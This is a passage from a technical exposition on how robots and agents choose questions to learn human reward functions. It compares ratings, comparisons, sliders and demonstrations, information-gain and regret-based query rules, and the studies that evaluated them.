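| Route | Probability under the policy | Standard deviation of predicted rating | Expected policy divergence |
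|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 0.495 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Shortcut | 0.495 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Behind the greenhouse | 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 |

A robot that chose questions only by uncertainty would ask about the greenhouse route. Expected policy divergence favours the two routes the robot uses, because their ratings would change its behaviour more. This reduces the number of questions, but it can slow learning if the greenhouse route is the best. The score also measures only how much behaviour would change, and a large change does not always bring a large gain in reward.

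In the simulated reaching task, the new rule reached the same performance as probability of improvement with fewer ratings, and the robot stopped asking for ratings after about 400 attempts, when its policy had settled. Probability of improvement also depended on restrictions such as considering only the latest batch of attempts. Removing these restrictions almost doubled the number of ratings it needed but hardly affected the new rule.

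The other test used a pendulum that the motor was too weak to lift directly, so the robot had to swing it backwards first. In simulation, the new rule needed less than half as many ratings as the old one. A real robot learned the swing in all three trials, using an average of about eight ratings per trial.

These numbers depend partly on thresholds that the researchers tuned for each task. The researchers did not run another rule on the real pendulum for comparison. The researchers themselves gave all the ratings on the real robots, so the results do not show how well the method works with people who are new to it.

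### How much one answer can carry

Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings because an answer to "which of these two is better?" carries at most one bit of information, while a rating out of ten could carry up to $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller of experiments where people identified simple stimuli that varied in one dimension. The answers carried between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. Judging a robot's movements is a different task, and a person's errors can greatly reduce the information a rating carries.

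If the robot's uncertainty about a behaviour has a standard deviation of $s$ points and the rater's error has one of $\sigma$, a rating carries

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits when both are Gaussian. With $s = 2$, this comes to 1.16 bits for an error of 1 point, 0.50 for 2 points and 0.27 for 3 points. A comparison that the person answers correctly 85% of the time carries 0.39 bits when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A rating therefore tells the robot more only while the rater's error stays below about 2.4 points. On the other hand, the person usually has to watch two behaviours to make a comparison and only one to give a rating.

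Comparisons become unreliable when the two behaviours are almost equally good. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason to use ratings, which people may find easier in such cases. But ratings that are easier to give do not necessarily distinguish the behaviours better. If the behaviours differ by 1 point and each rating has an error of 2 points, the ratings rank them correctly only 64% of the time.

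The paper also notes that people draw the lines between rating classes in different places. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces a method called R4 and tests it with eight people, who often gave different ratings to behaviours that had earned similar returns. A simulated rater gave such behaviours similar ratings. R4 still learned almost as well from the people as from the simulated rater. Some of the variation in people's ratings may not have been error, since participants may have cared about things that the simulator's reward left out.

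An agent with several raters can estimate how much to trust each one. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) simulated four trainers who judged single actions "right" or "wrong" and were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Once the agent knows these rates, the 30% trainer is more useful than the 60% trainer, because reversing the 30% trainer's answers makes them 70% correct. When the agent assumed a fixed reliability of 80%, it learned poorly from trainers whose true reliability differed.

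The agent asked about the actions whose merits it was least sure of. In simulated blood-glucose control, this kept a virtual adult in the target range 89% of the time during training, compared with 80% with randomly chosen questions and 61% with no human feedback. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing questions this way made almost no difference. The agent could also learn from the environment's own reward throughout, so the results concern how human answers can speed up learning rather than how to recover an unknown reward from them.

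### When the rater's standards rise

A fixed error rate cannot describe a rater whose standards change. Suppose the garden's owner gives 5 out of 10 to a trip that is as good as the robot's recent ones, and adds or subtracts a point for each point by which a trip is better or worse. As the robot improves, the owner expects more and gives the same trip a lower rating.

| Trip | True quality | Owner's standard at the time | Rating |
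|---|---|---|---|
| Early, poor | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Early, good | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Late, poor | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Late, good | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The early trip of quality 4 got a higher rating than the late trip of quality 7. A straight line fitted to all four ratings rises by only 0.14 rating points for each point of quality, when it should rise by 1. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because the errors depend on the robot's progress and so do not average out.

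The Gaussian process can make the problem worse because it models errors as random, so the contradictory ratings may raise its estimate of the noise in the owner's ratings. A higher estimate makes it harder for a question to pass the threshold $\sigma(o)/\sqrt{\beta}$, and the robot may stop asking while its model is still wrong. The grasping and pendulum trials do not test this, because each involved few ratings from people who knew the method.

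Comparisons avoid the problem because the owner judges both trips by the same standard. The choice of pairs still matters. If the robot asks the owner to compare early trips only with each other, and late trips only with each other, it learns that the trip of quality 4 is better than the trip of quality 2, and that the trip of quality 9 is better than the trip of quality 7, but it has no direct evidence about how early trips compare with late ones. One comparison between the trips of quality 7 and 4 completes the order.

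The robot can also correct the early ratings by asking the owner to rate an old trip again. The trip of quality 4, which once got a 6, would now get a 1. This five-point drop equals the rise in the owner's standard.

The response model can also include the person's moving standard. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They therefore model approval as an ordinary comparison between the behaviour the robot showed and the behaviour the person expected, using the usual logistic curve. Under this model, disapproval of the late trip of quality 7 means that it was worse than the expected trip of quality 8, and is no longer evidence that the trip was bad in itself. However, the robot never sees the expected behaviour and has to estimate it.

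### Saying by how much

A slider between two behaviours combines features of both formats. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let a person place it anywhere from −1, a strong preference for one behaviour, to 1, a strong preference for the other. Zero means no preference. Without noise, the position is

$$\psi = \frac{G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

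cut off at −1 and 1. Here $\delta$ is the largest difference in return between any two available behaviours, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it at which the person pushes the slider all the way. People use the slider differently, so the robot learns $\alpha$ along with the weights of the reward. The full model adds Gaussian noise and rounds the position to the nearest step.

For a reward with two unknown weights, a plain choice rules out all weights on one side of a line. If the robot knows $\alpha\delta$, an exact slider position short of the ends narrows the weights to a single line. Wilde and colleagues proved that with noiseless answers to the same questions, the slider never leaves a larger worst-case error than a plain choice.

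They compared the slider with a three-way choice (the first behaviour, the second, or about equal) in a driving simulation with ten reward features and 284 simulated users, who each answered 20 questions. The pairs of behaviours were chosen by information gain, at random, or by maximum regret, which picks two behaviours that would each score badly if the other were the right one. *Alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, and *relative reward* is the learned behaviour's share of the best possible reward.

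| Rule | Alignment, choice | Alignment, slider | Relative reward, choice | Relative reward, slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The slider helped under every rule for choosing questions. In this task, random questions with a slider did about as well as carefully chosen questions with a three-way choice. Maximum regret led to a less accurate reward function than information gain but to equally good driving. However, the simulated users answered according to the robot's own response model with a noise level of 0.1, whereas the researchers set the level at 0.35 for real people after pilot trials.

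In two user studies, people taught a robot arm how to serve a drink, answering ten questions under each method. The first study, with 18 participants, found that with random questions, learning from the slider predicted people's later slider answers better than learning from three-way choices. The second, with 14 participants, found the same when the robot chose questions by information gain. In the first study, choosing questions by information gain also worked better than choosing them at random. Neither study tested choosing questions by maximum regret.

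The robot's final movement is a harder test, and participants' ratings of it did not differ significantly between the slider and the three-way choice. They found the three-way choice slightly easier to use and no less expressive. With ten questions and only 120 possible movements, a rough idea of what the person wanted may have been enough to find a good movement.

The slider only partly solves the problem of changing standards. Any standard that applies equally to both behaviours cancels out, as in an ordinary comparison. But an owner who has grown used to good trips may start to push the slider further for the same difference in quality. The model has a single $\alpha$ for each person, so the robot would mistake this for a larger difference in reward.

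### Choosing the kind of question

Jeon and colleagues treat every answer as a choice from a set of options, so an agent that uses their model can also choose which kind of answer to ask for. The designer's main task is to decide what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for.

| What the person does | Options in the model |
|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two behaviours on show |
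| Gives a demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have made |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or letting it carry on |
| Approves or disapproves | The behaviour on show or the one the person expected |

Some of these sets are only implicit, and a wrong guess about them leads to wrong conclusions. For example, a robot that never moves would literally satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water". But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and a model can account for this if it includes the other instructions the person could have given.

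If the agent has a response model for each kind of question, it can compute the information gain of each and ask the kind with the highest gain. It can also weigh the gain against the time the answer takes. The best kind of question may change as the agent learns. Suppose the garden has ten routes, the owner likes one of them 4 points more than the rest, and the robot doesn't know which. An owner as reliable as before would pick the favourite over one other route 85% of the time, but would demonstrate it out of all ten only 39% of the time, because any of the nine other routes could be demonstrated by mistake.

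| What the robot knows | Information from a demonstration | Information from the best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Any of ten routes may be the favourite | 0.41 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Only two routes remain possible | 0.18 bits | 0.39 bits |

At first, a demonstration is much better than a comparison, since most pairs of routes don't include the favourite. Once only two routes could still be the favourite, a comparison between them is better because it leaves out the other eight, which could only add noise.

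Jeon and colleagues found the same order in simulation. Their agent learned most from demonstrations at first, and comparisons became better later for fine-tuning. It had ten questions to learn how much to value three colours in 25-by-25 grid worlds, and they tested it in four worlds it had not seen. An agent that could use both types of question ended with lower regret than one that used only demonstrations, and needed fewer questions to get there than one that used only comparisons.

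The simulated person never made a mistake, so noise cannot explain that result. A likely reason is that a demonstration shows only the person's favourite route. Two reward functions with the same best route produce the same demonstration, but they may rank two inferior routes differently, which a comparison can reveal. The selection rule in this experiment measured how many candidate reward functions would remain after an answer, rather than information gain. It used the average for demonstrations and the worst case for comparisons, which favours demonstrations. The experiment therefore supports the general order more strongly than any particular moment for switching.

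*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that demonstrations carry the most information when the person is highly reliable, and that comparisons gain an advantage as the person becomes less reliable. An agent that overestimates how well someone can demonstrate may therefore ask for too many demonstrations.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also argues for combining ratings and comparisons when the task is to find the best few items in a list. It draws on earlier studies to argue that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can be cheaper to collect and easier to give, while comparisons can be much better at ordering the top contenders once those are known. Like the robot with ten routes, an agent could use ratings to discard the weak candidates and then ask the person to compare the rest.

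The same number of questions can take different amounts of work to answer, so *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gave ten expert users 21 minutes with each of two tools. One showed pairs of behaviours, and the other let users explore and compare whole groups. The group tool led to an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and to a better policy in seven of the ten sessions. The study did not include ratings, but it shows that the interface can greatly affect the results even when every answer is a comparison.

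## Choosing the question that tells most about the reward

A robot that learns from comparisons has to choose which two behaviours to show. If people never made mistakes, it could pick the pair that splits the possible rewards in half, as in bisection. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) adapts this idea to fallible people and continuous movements such as driving. Its rule, *volume removal*, selects the comparison whose answer should rule out as much of the posterior over rewards as possible. The robot constructs each pair of movements itself, within the car's physical limits. In simulated driving, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or did not construct their own.

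### Volume removal and the question that teaches nothing

A fallible answer never rules out a reward completely, so "removing" one needs a definition. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, write it out step by step. The robot applies Bayes' rule but does not rescale the resulting products to add up to 1. The amount by which their sum falls short of 1 is the volume removed. That sum is simply $P(a)$, the probability that the robot gave to answer $a$ beforehand. Averaged over the possible answers, the expected volume removed is therefore

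$$\sum_a P(a)\,\big(1 - P(a)\big) = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2$$

The score depends only on how evenly the robot's predictions are spread over the answers. With two options, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot assigns both answers equal probability, whatever the reason.

Suppose the garden robot does not know how fast to drive. It considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, each extra kilometre per hour adds 2 points to a trip, and under the other it subtracts 2. As before, the owner chooses correctly 85% of the time when one option is worth 4 points more than the other. The robot can ask four questions, and driving into the pond loses 8 points under either reward function.

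| Question | Chance of the first option under the two rewards | Expected volume removed | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy once the reward is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h or 2 km/h? | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.20 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 4.1 km/h or 3.9 km/h? | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.995 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 4 km/h or 4 km/h? | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
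| Along the path or into the pond? | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.20 bits | 0.20 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly gives a low score to the question about the pond, because the robot can already predict the answer. But it gives the other three questions the same top score, even though one of them compares a trip with itself. If the owner answers "6 km/h" to the first question, the unscaled weight of the reward for speed falls from 0.5 to 0.485, and that of the other reward falls from 0.5 to 0.015. If the owner picks either of the identical trips, both unscaled weights fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The total weight halves in both cases, but after the choice between identical trips, rescaling returns both weights to 0.5.

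Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query made of identical behaviours always reaches the highest possible score under volume removal. The method had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. The researchers explain that the search for the best pair usually stops at a local optimum, which may be far more informative than the identical pair at the global optimum, so a more thorough search could have produced worse questions.

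### An unsure robot and a sure person

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain about the reward. Computed directly, this would require a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. Bayes' rule gives an easier route. For a reward $R$ and an answer $a$,

$$\frac{P(R \mid a)}{P(R)} = \frac{P(a \mid R)}{P(a)}$$

The expected logarithm of the left side is the information that the answer gives about the reward. It must equal the expected logarithm of the right side, so

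$$I(R; a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(a \mid R)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(a)\big] = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(a \mid R)\big]$$

Here $H(a)$ is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. $\mathbb{E}_R[H(a \mid R)]$ is the entropy that would remain if the robot knew the reward, which comes entirely from the person's unreliability. A good question has a high $H(a)$ and a low $\mathbb{E}_R[H(a \mid R)]$, which means the robot cannot predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

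In the table, the robot is just as unsure about the answer to "6 or 2?" as about the answer to "4.1 or 3.9?". Knowing the reward would leave only 0.20 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, so that answer gives 0.80 bits of information about the reward. Knowing the reward would hardly help predict the second answer, because the two speeds differ by only 0.4 points and the owner would choose almost at random. That answer gives about 0.005 bits, roughly 150 times less. For identical trips, the two entropies are equal and the gain is zero, the lowest possible score.

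The formula also shows when volume removal is safe. If the person always answers correctly and the options always differ in value, $\mathbb{E}_R[H(a \mid R)]$ is zero. With two options, both rules then prefer the question with the most evenly balanced predictions. The rules prefer different questions when people make mistakes, which happens most often when the options are close in value.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives an example from driving. A car must learn its owner's preferred merging speed, which is known to be between 20 and 30 mph. To halve the range, it could ask whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better, but the owner could not tell the two apart. Bisection works only if the person can distinguish the options, and the information-gain rule accounts for this through the response model.

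### Estimating the gain from samples

The robot cannot usually calculate these averages exactly, because the reward weights can take infinitely many values. It estimates them from a sample of $M$ reward functions drawn from the posterior:

1. For each sampled reward $i$, use the response model to compute the probabilities $p_i$ of the possible answers.
2. Average these probabilities over the sample and take the entropy of the result.
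3. Take the entropy of each $p_i$ separately and average those entropies.
4. Subtract the second number from the first.

In symbols,

$$I(R; a) \approx H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Averaging the probabilities before taking the entropy gives a different result from averaging the separate entropies. In the table, the probabilities 0.97 and 0.03 average to 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit, while their separate entropies are 0.20 bits each. The score is high only when the sampled rewards make confident predictions that disagree.

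The robot can use the same sample to score every possible question, so the amount of computation grows at the same rate as for volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues scored 500,000 randomly generated pairs before each question. Sampling is harder for a neural network with many parameters, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) proposes a method for that case.

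The rule is greedy, but Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee that a greedy robot needs at most about 2.3 times as many questions as the best possible sequence to collect at least 90% of that sequence's information. Their proof relies on a classical result about choosing a fixed set of items, but a robot that adapts each question to the previous answers faces a different problem. The proof therefore supports the greedy rule less firmly than the theorem's wording suggests.

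### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: a simple mathematical system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and an arm that reaches past obstacles. In each, they simulated 100 people with random reward weights who answered according to the logistic model. Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal did in all four tasks, and the simulated people gave far fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones.

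Early mistakes do the most damage because the robot bases its later questions on them. Information gain also helps most at this stage, which makes sense because the robot is still unsure about large differences and can easily find questions that are informative and easy to answer. Later, only fine distinctions remain, and any question about them is hard. However, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Much of the reason its questions are easier than volume removal's must therefore be that it avoids the near-identical pairs that volume removal favours.

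The researchers also tested a third answer, "about equal". Their model has a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference that a person notices. The probability of choosing the first behaviour is

$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\delta - [G(\xi_1) - G(\xi_2)]\big)}$$

and likewise for the second, while the probability of "about equal" is $(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\xi_1)\,P(\xi_2)$. With $\delta = 1$, the value in their experiments, a person who sees two identical behaviours says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each behaviour 27% of the time.

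Letting people answer "about equal" reduced mistakes and sped up learning under both rules. Part of the benefit came from what that answer revealed about the reward. When the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, learning slowed noticeably in three of the four tasks. The option also helped when the robot had to learn a person's threshold for giving it.

Bıyık and colleagues note that the third answer, "about equal", stops the identical pair from being the best possible query under volume removal. However, the identical pair can still score higher than a more informative question. At $\delta = 1$, its expected volume removal is 0.64, while a question that splits the candidates in half and that everyone can answer with certainty scores only 0.50, because nobody would ever choose the third answer. Under information gain, the identical pair still scores zero.

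In a user study, 15 participants taught the simulated car and tossing robot, and 12 taught a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule chose them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Several of the pairs chosen by volume removal looked the same to them. In the car and tossing tasks, participants also watched the final behaviour learned under each rule and preferred the one learned through information gain.

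These results are good evidence against volume removal. They give less support for active selection in general, because the user study had no random questions for comparison. The researchers also had participants rank the features by importance before they started, to make their answers more consistent. People who have not yet thought about what they want may find the same questions harder.

The rule also accounts for only one source of difficulty, which is that the options are close in value. People may struggle with a pair for other reasons, for instance if one trip is faster, noisier and closer to the flowers than the other. Bıyık and colleagues experimented with a penalty for pairs that differ in several features, as part of a rule for deciding when to stop asking.

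Basu and colleagues instead asked people, after each comparison, which feature mattered most to their choice. In a small pilot study, they estimated people's reliability $\beta$ at 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with the extra question. At these values, people who judge a difference in reward correctly 85% of the time in a plain comparison would judge it correctly over 99% of the time with the extra question. Thinking about the reason may have helped people choose, but the researchers point out that the comparisons themselves may have been easier, because the robot selected pairs that differed in only a few features when it intended to ask the extra question.

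### Rewards that are not weighted sums

These experiments assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Such a reward is always highest at the edge of the features' range. For example, if a robot is learning to putt a golf ball and the only features are the speed and angle of the shot, the reward can favour harder or softer shots, and shots further left or right, but never a medium shot towards the middle.

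Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, dropped this assumption by modelling the reward as a Gaussian process, the kind of model that Daniel and colleagues fitted to ratings. Sampling whole functions would be slow, since the robot would need new samples for every behaviour it considered. They therefore derived an approximate formula for the information gain that uses the predicted difference in reward between the two behaviours, the robot's uncertainty about that difference and the noise in the person's answers. As before, the information gain is zero for a pair of identical behaviours.

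Ten people tested the method on a real robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person secretly gave every target a different score from 2 to 9, then answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods.

| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions of new answers | Rating of the final shot, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | By information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
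| Weighted sum | By information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method did significantly better than the other two on both measures. The predictions covered only five new questions per person, so the difference between 74% and 62% amounts to six answers out of 50. Shots were rated worse on average when the robot used the weighted sum with well-chosen questions than when it used the flexible model with random ones. Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about the candidate rewards in the robot's model. If none of them resembles what the person wants, the robot can become certain of the wrong reward.

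The same paper's simulations show how the choice of test set can hide the benefit of active questions. Most randomly generated movements are dull, such as the car edging back and forth or the tossing robot missing the object. The researchers warn that if such movements dominate the test set, random questions can appear as good as or better than chosen ones, because they are drawn from the same kind of dull movements. They therefore tested on a deliberately varied set of movements.

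### Choosing among reward functions

A person can also compare reward functions instead of behaviours. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from the problem that engineers usually adjust a reward function by trial and error, so the final version may work only in the situation where they tested it.

In their example, Alice is setting up an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. At first she rewards only a low price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stopover. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 direct flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because none of her tests led the assistant to choose one wrongly, and the assistant books one the next time it shops.

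An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's final function only as evidence about what she wants. The assistant assumes that the function leads to good behaviour in the situation where she tested it, and remains unsure about everything else. But the assistant learns from the function only that the $7 flight was best, so it still doesn't know how she feels about overnight flights.

Active inverse reward design asks Alice to choose from a small set of reward functions. One set contains two functions that both ignore stops. One of them would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight that Alice wants most, but her choice of the daytime flight reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight. The response model judges each function $w$ by the behaviour $\pi_w$ that it produces:

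$$P(w \mid R) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G(\pi_w, R)\big)$$

The assistant uses information gain to choose the set. Scoring every set of five from a pool of 100 functions would require about 75 million evaluations, so the assistant builds the set one function at a time, always adding the one that raises the information gain most. This takes only about 500 evaluations, and in the researchers' tests it worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets.

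Alice can also answer a *feature query*, in which she adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the assistant holds the rest fixed. This lets her choose among many reward functions without inspecting each one. The assistant selects which features to ask about and can also choose the fixed weights to make her answer as informative as possible.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on a grid where the agent had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. After each of 20 queries, they measured regret in 100 new environments that shared the same true reward. Regret was lowest with actively chosen sets, higher with random sets, and highest with the original method. The advantage over random sets grew with time, probably because a random question is rarely about the little that is still uncertain.

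In one test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the assistant modeled it as a weighted sum of the features. The assistant ended up with very little uncertainty about the reward but still had high regret in the new environments. When its model included interactions, it could learn them even though every function it showed the person was a weighted sum.

The tests used only simulated people, who were exactly as reliable as the assistant assumed and no worse at choosing from large sets than from small ones. A real person might find five reward functions hard to compare, so a designer cannot use these experiments to decide how large the sets should be.

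### When the robot starts with the wrong belief

Starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons can go wrong if the person demonstrating paid attention to only part of the task. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee may keep the cup upright and away from a laptop but forget how close the arm comes to people. The robot may then learn that distance to people does not matter.

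When the robot is confident about something but wrong, information gain tends to steer questions away from it. In the table, the question "6 or 2?" had an information gain of 0.80 bits when both rewards were equally probable. If careless demonstrations have made the robot 97% sure that the owner likes speed, the same question has a gain of only 0.13 bits. The robot may choose other questions first, even if it is wrong about speed.

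*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the robot's distribution over the reward weights before the robot asks any questions. An existing method uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person taught poorly, and a language model identifies which of those are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the weights of the irrelevant ones are close to zero. The ordinary information-gain rule then selects questions about the poorly taught features, because most of the uncertainty is now about them.

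In simulations with a robot arm, this improved the true reward of the behaviours the robot rated highest by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. Another version kept the original belief and chose questions only for what they would reveal about the poorly taught features. Learning was faster with the corrected belief, which suggests that the wrong starting belief had slowed learning more than the choice of questions had.

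The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about, for example by asking them to focus on the distance to people. In a study with 12 participants, the corrected belief and these explanations each improved the learned reward, and worked best together. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation. But in simulations where the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first and then made the results worse. A person who looks only at the distance to people gives no information about how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. Some participants complained of a similar problem, including one who wasn't sure how much to prioritise the highlighted feature over the others.

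The user study gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so it does not show what happens when the detection fails. The simulations did include such errors, and the robot sometimes discarded what it had learned about a well-taught feature and had to learn it again.

### How many questions the rule saves

Each answer can take a long time to collect when the person has to experience the behaviour. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider devices that help people walk, such as exoskeletons. The effect of a control setting on a particular person's body is not known in advance, so the device has to try the setting, measure the result and ask whether the person prefers it to the previous one. Park and Collins estimate that this takes about two minutes.

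They compared three ways of choosing the next setting, using 30 simulated people. The third, *lookahead*, simulates the possible measurements and answers, updates the device's beliefs for each, and estimates how much uncertainty would remain about a range of other close comparisons. The table shows how many questions each method needed to predict people's preferences with 10% error.

| Method | Questions | Time at two minutes each |
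|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
| Lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

Information gain reduced the number of questions by about 40%, but the reduction depends on the task. The 10% target covered many pairs of nearly equal value. On pairs that differed more clearly, lookahead reached it after only about 50 questions. The advantage of information gain shrank as the number of measured outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested, information gain needed more questions than random selection. Park and Collins suggest that in such large spaces the rule tends to select questions from regions where the device has hardly any data. The sampled rewards differ strongly there, but only because each one extrapolates differently, and resolving those differences may reveal little about the rest of the space.

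### Information that changes no decision

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes information gain as the state of the art for choosing comparisons, but repeats the main objection to it, that reducing uncertainty about the reward may be the wrong goal. Wilde and colleagues had raised this objection earlier, along with a rule based on regret. Suppose the garden robot is also unsure whether the owner minds it driving on the gravel by the garage, with as much at stake as in "6 or 2?". A question about the gravel is worth 0.80 bits, while asking about the path and the flower bed was worth only 0.33 bits at the robot's original probabilities. If it chose by information gain, the robot would ask about the gravel first, although no sensible route from the shed to the house crosses it.

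Choosing queries by information gain avoids some useless questions. If two reward functions predict the same answer to a query, the difference between them adds nothing to that query's information gain, so the robot never tries to learn differences that the person's answers cannot reveal.

The best reply to the objection is that the robot may later do a different job, such as fetching tools from the garage, for which it needs to know about the gravel. Similarly, Alice's view of overnight flights made no difference to her first purchase but decided a later one. Mindermann and colleagues measured regret in environments the agent had not seen while learning, so their results support this reply.

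Park and Collins found a similar pattern. After 1,000 questions, information gain and lookahead led to about equally good control settings when the device could use its full range. They then reused what each method had learned under 210 different sets of restrictions, like those that other devices or safety rules might impose, and lookahead came closest to the best available setting. This is weaker support for the reply, because lookahead had also learned more accurately how each setting affects the body, which could explain part of the difference.

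The reply also works only if the robot could ask about what the new job involves while doing the old one. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their method cannot learn the value of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If no such flights were on offer during training, no choice between reward functions would reveal what Alice thinks of overnight flights.

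## Choosing the question that most reduces regret

The question about the gravel would give the garden robot 0.80 bits of information but no extra reward, because the robot would take the same route to the house whatever the owner answered. To avoid such questions, a robot can score each possible question by how much the answer should reduce its regret, the return it loses by not knowing what the owner wants.

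Researchers have proposed several such scores, all called "regret-based", which can select different questions. Minimax regret elicitation is based on the worst reward function that is still possible and uses no probabilities. The expected value of information averages over the posterior. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) look for the pair of possible users where mistaking one for the other would cause the most regret, weighting that regret by the probability of both.

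### Limiting the worst case

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from ranges. Their robot knows only the lowest and highest possible reward for each action in each state. For every policy, it considers the largest regret under any reward function within these ranges, and it picks the policy for which this number is smallest:

$$\mathrm{MMR} = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)$$

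Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions within the ranges. Regan and Boutilier compare this to a game in which the robot chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the reward function that maximizes that policy's regret. If the resulting regret is 3 points, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than 3 points, as long as the person's true reward function is within the ranges.

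Most earlier work on uncertain decision processes used *maximin*, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. Suppose the path is worth exactly 6 points and the shortcut anything from 5 to 15. Maximin picks the path because the shortcut might be worth only 5, even though the path could be as much as 9 points worse than the shortcut. If the robot has to commit to one route, minimax regret picks the shortcut, which is at most 1 point worse than the path.

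To narrow the ranges, the robot asks *bound queries*, such as "Is crossing the flower bed worth at least 4 points?" A designer can avoid asking people to judge numbers by rephrasing the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose the path is worth 6 and the shortcut anything from −2 to 10. The robot plans to take the path, which has a maximum regret of 4, and asks whether the shortcut is worth at least 4, the middle of its range. If the owner says no, the path is certainly better, and the maximum regret falls to 0. If the owner says yes, the shortcut is worth between 4 and 10, so the robot switches to it, which lowers the maximum regret to 2.

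To choose which range to ask about, the robot can use Regan and Boutilier's *current solution* rule, which works better than picking the widest range. The rule multiplies the width of each range by how often the robot would take the corresponding action in that state. It does this for the robot's own policy and for the policy that would be best under the adversary's reward function, then asks about the range with the highest product. The gravel scores zero because neither policy crosses it.

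They compared the two rules on 20 random decision processes, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the robot had a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed more questions to prove that it was good. By the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range each time narrowed them to 15.6%, so the robot learned much more about the reward function, but its regret fell more slowly.

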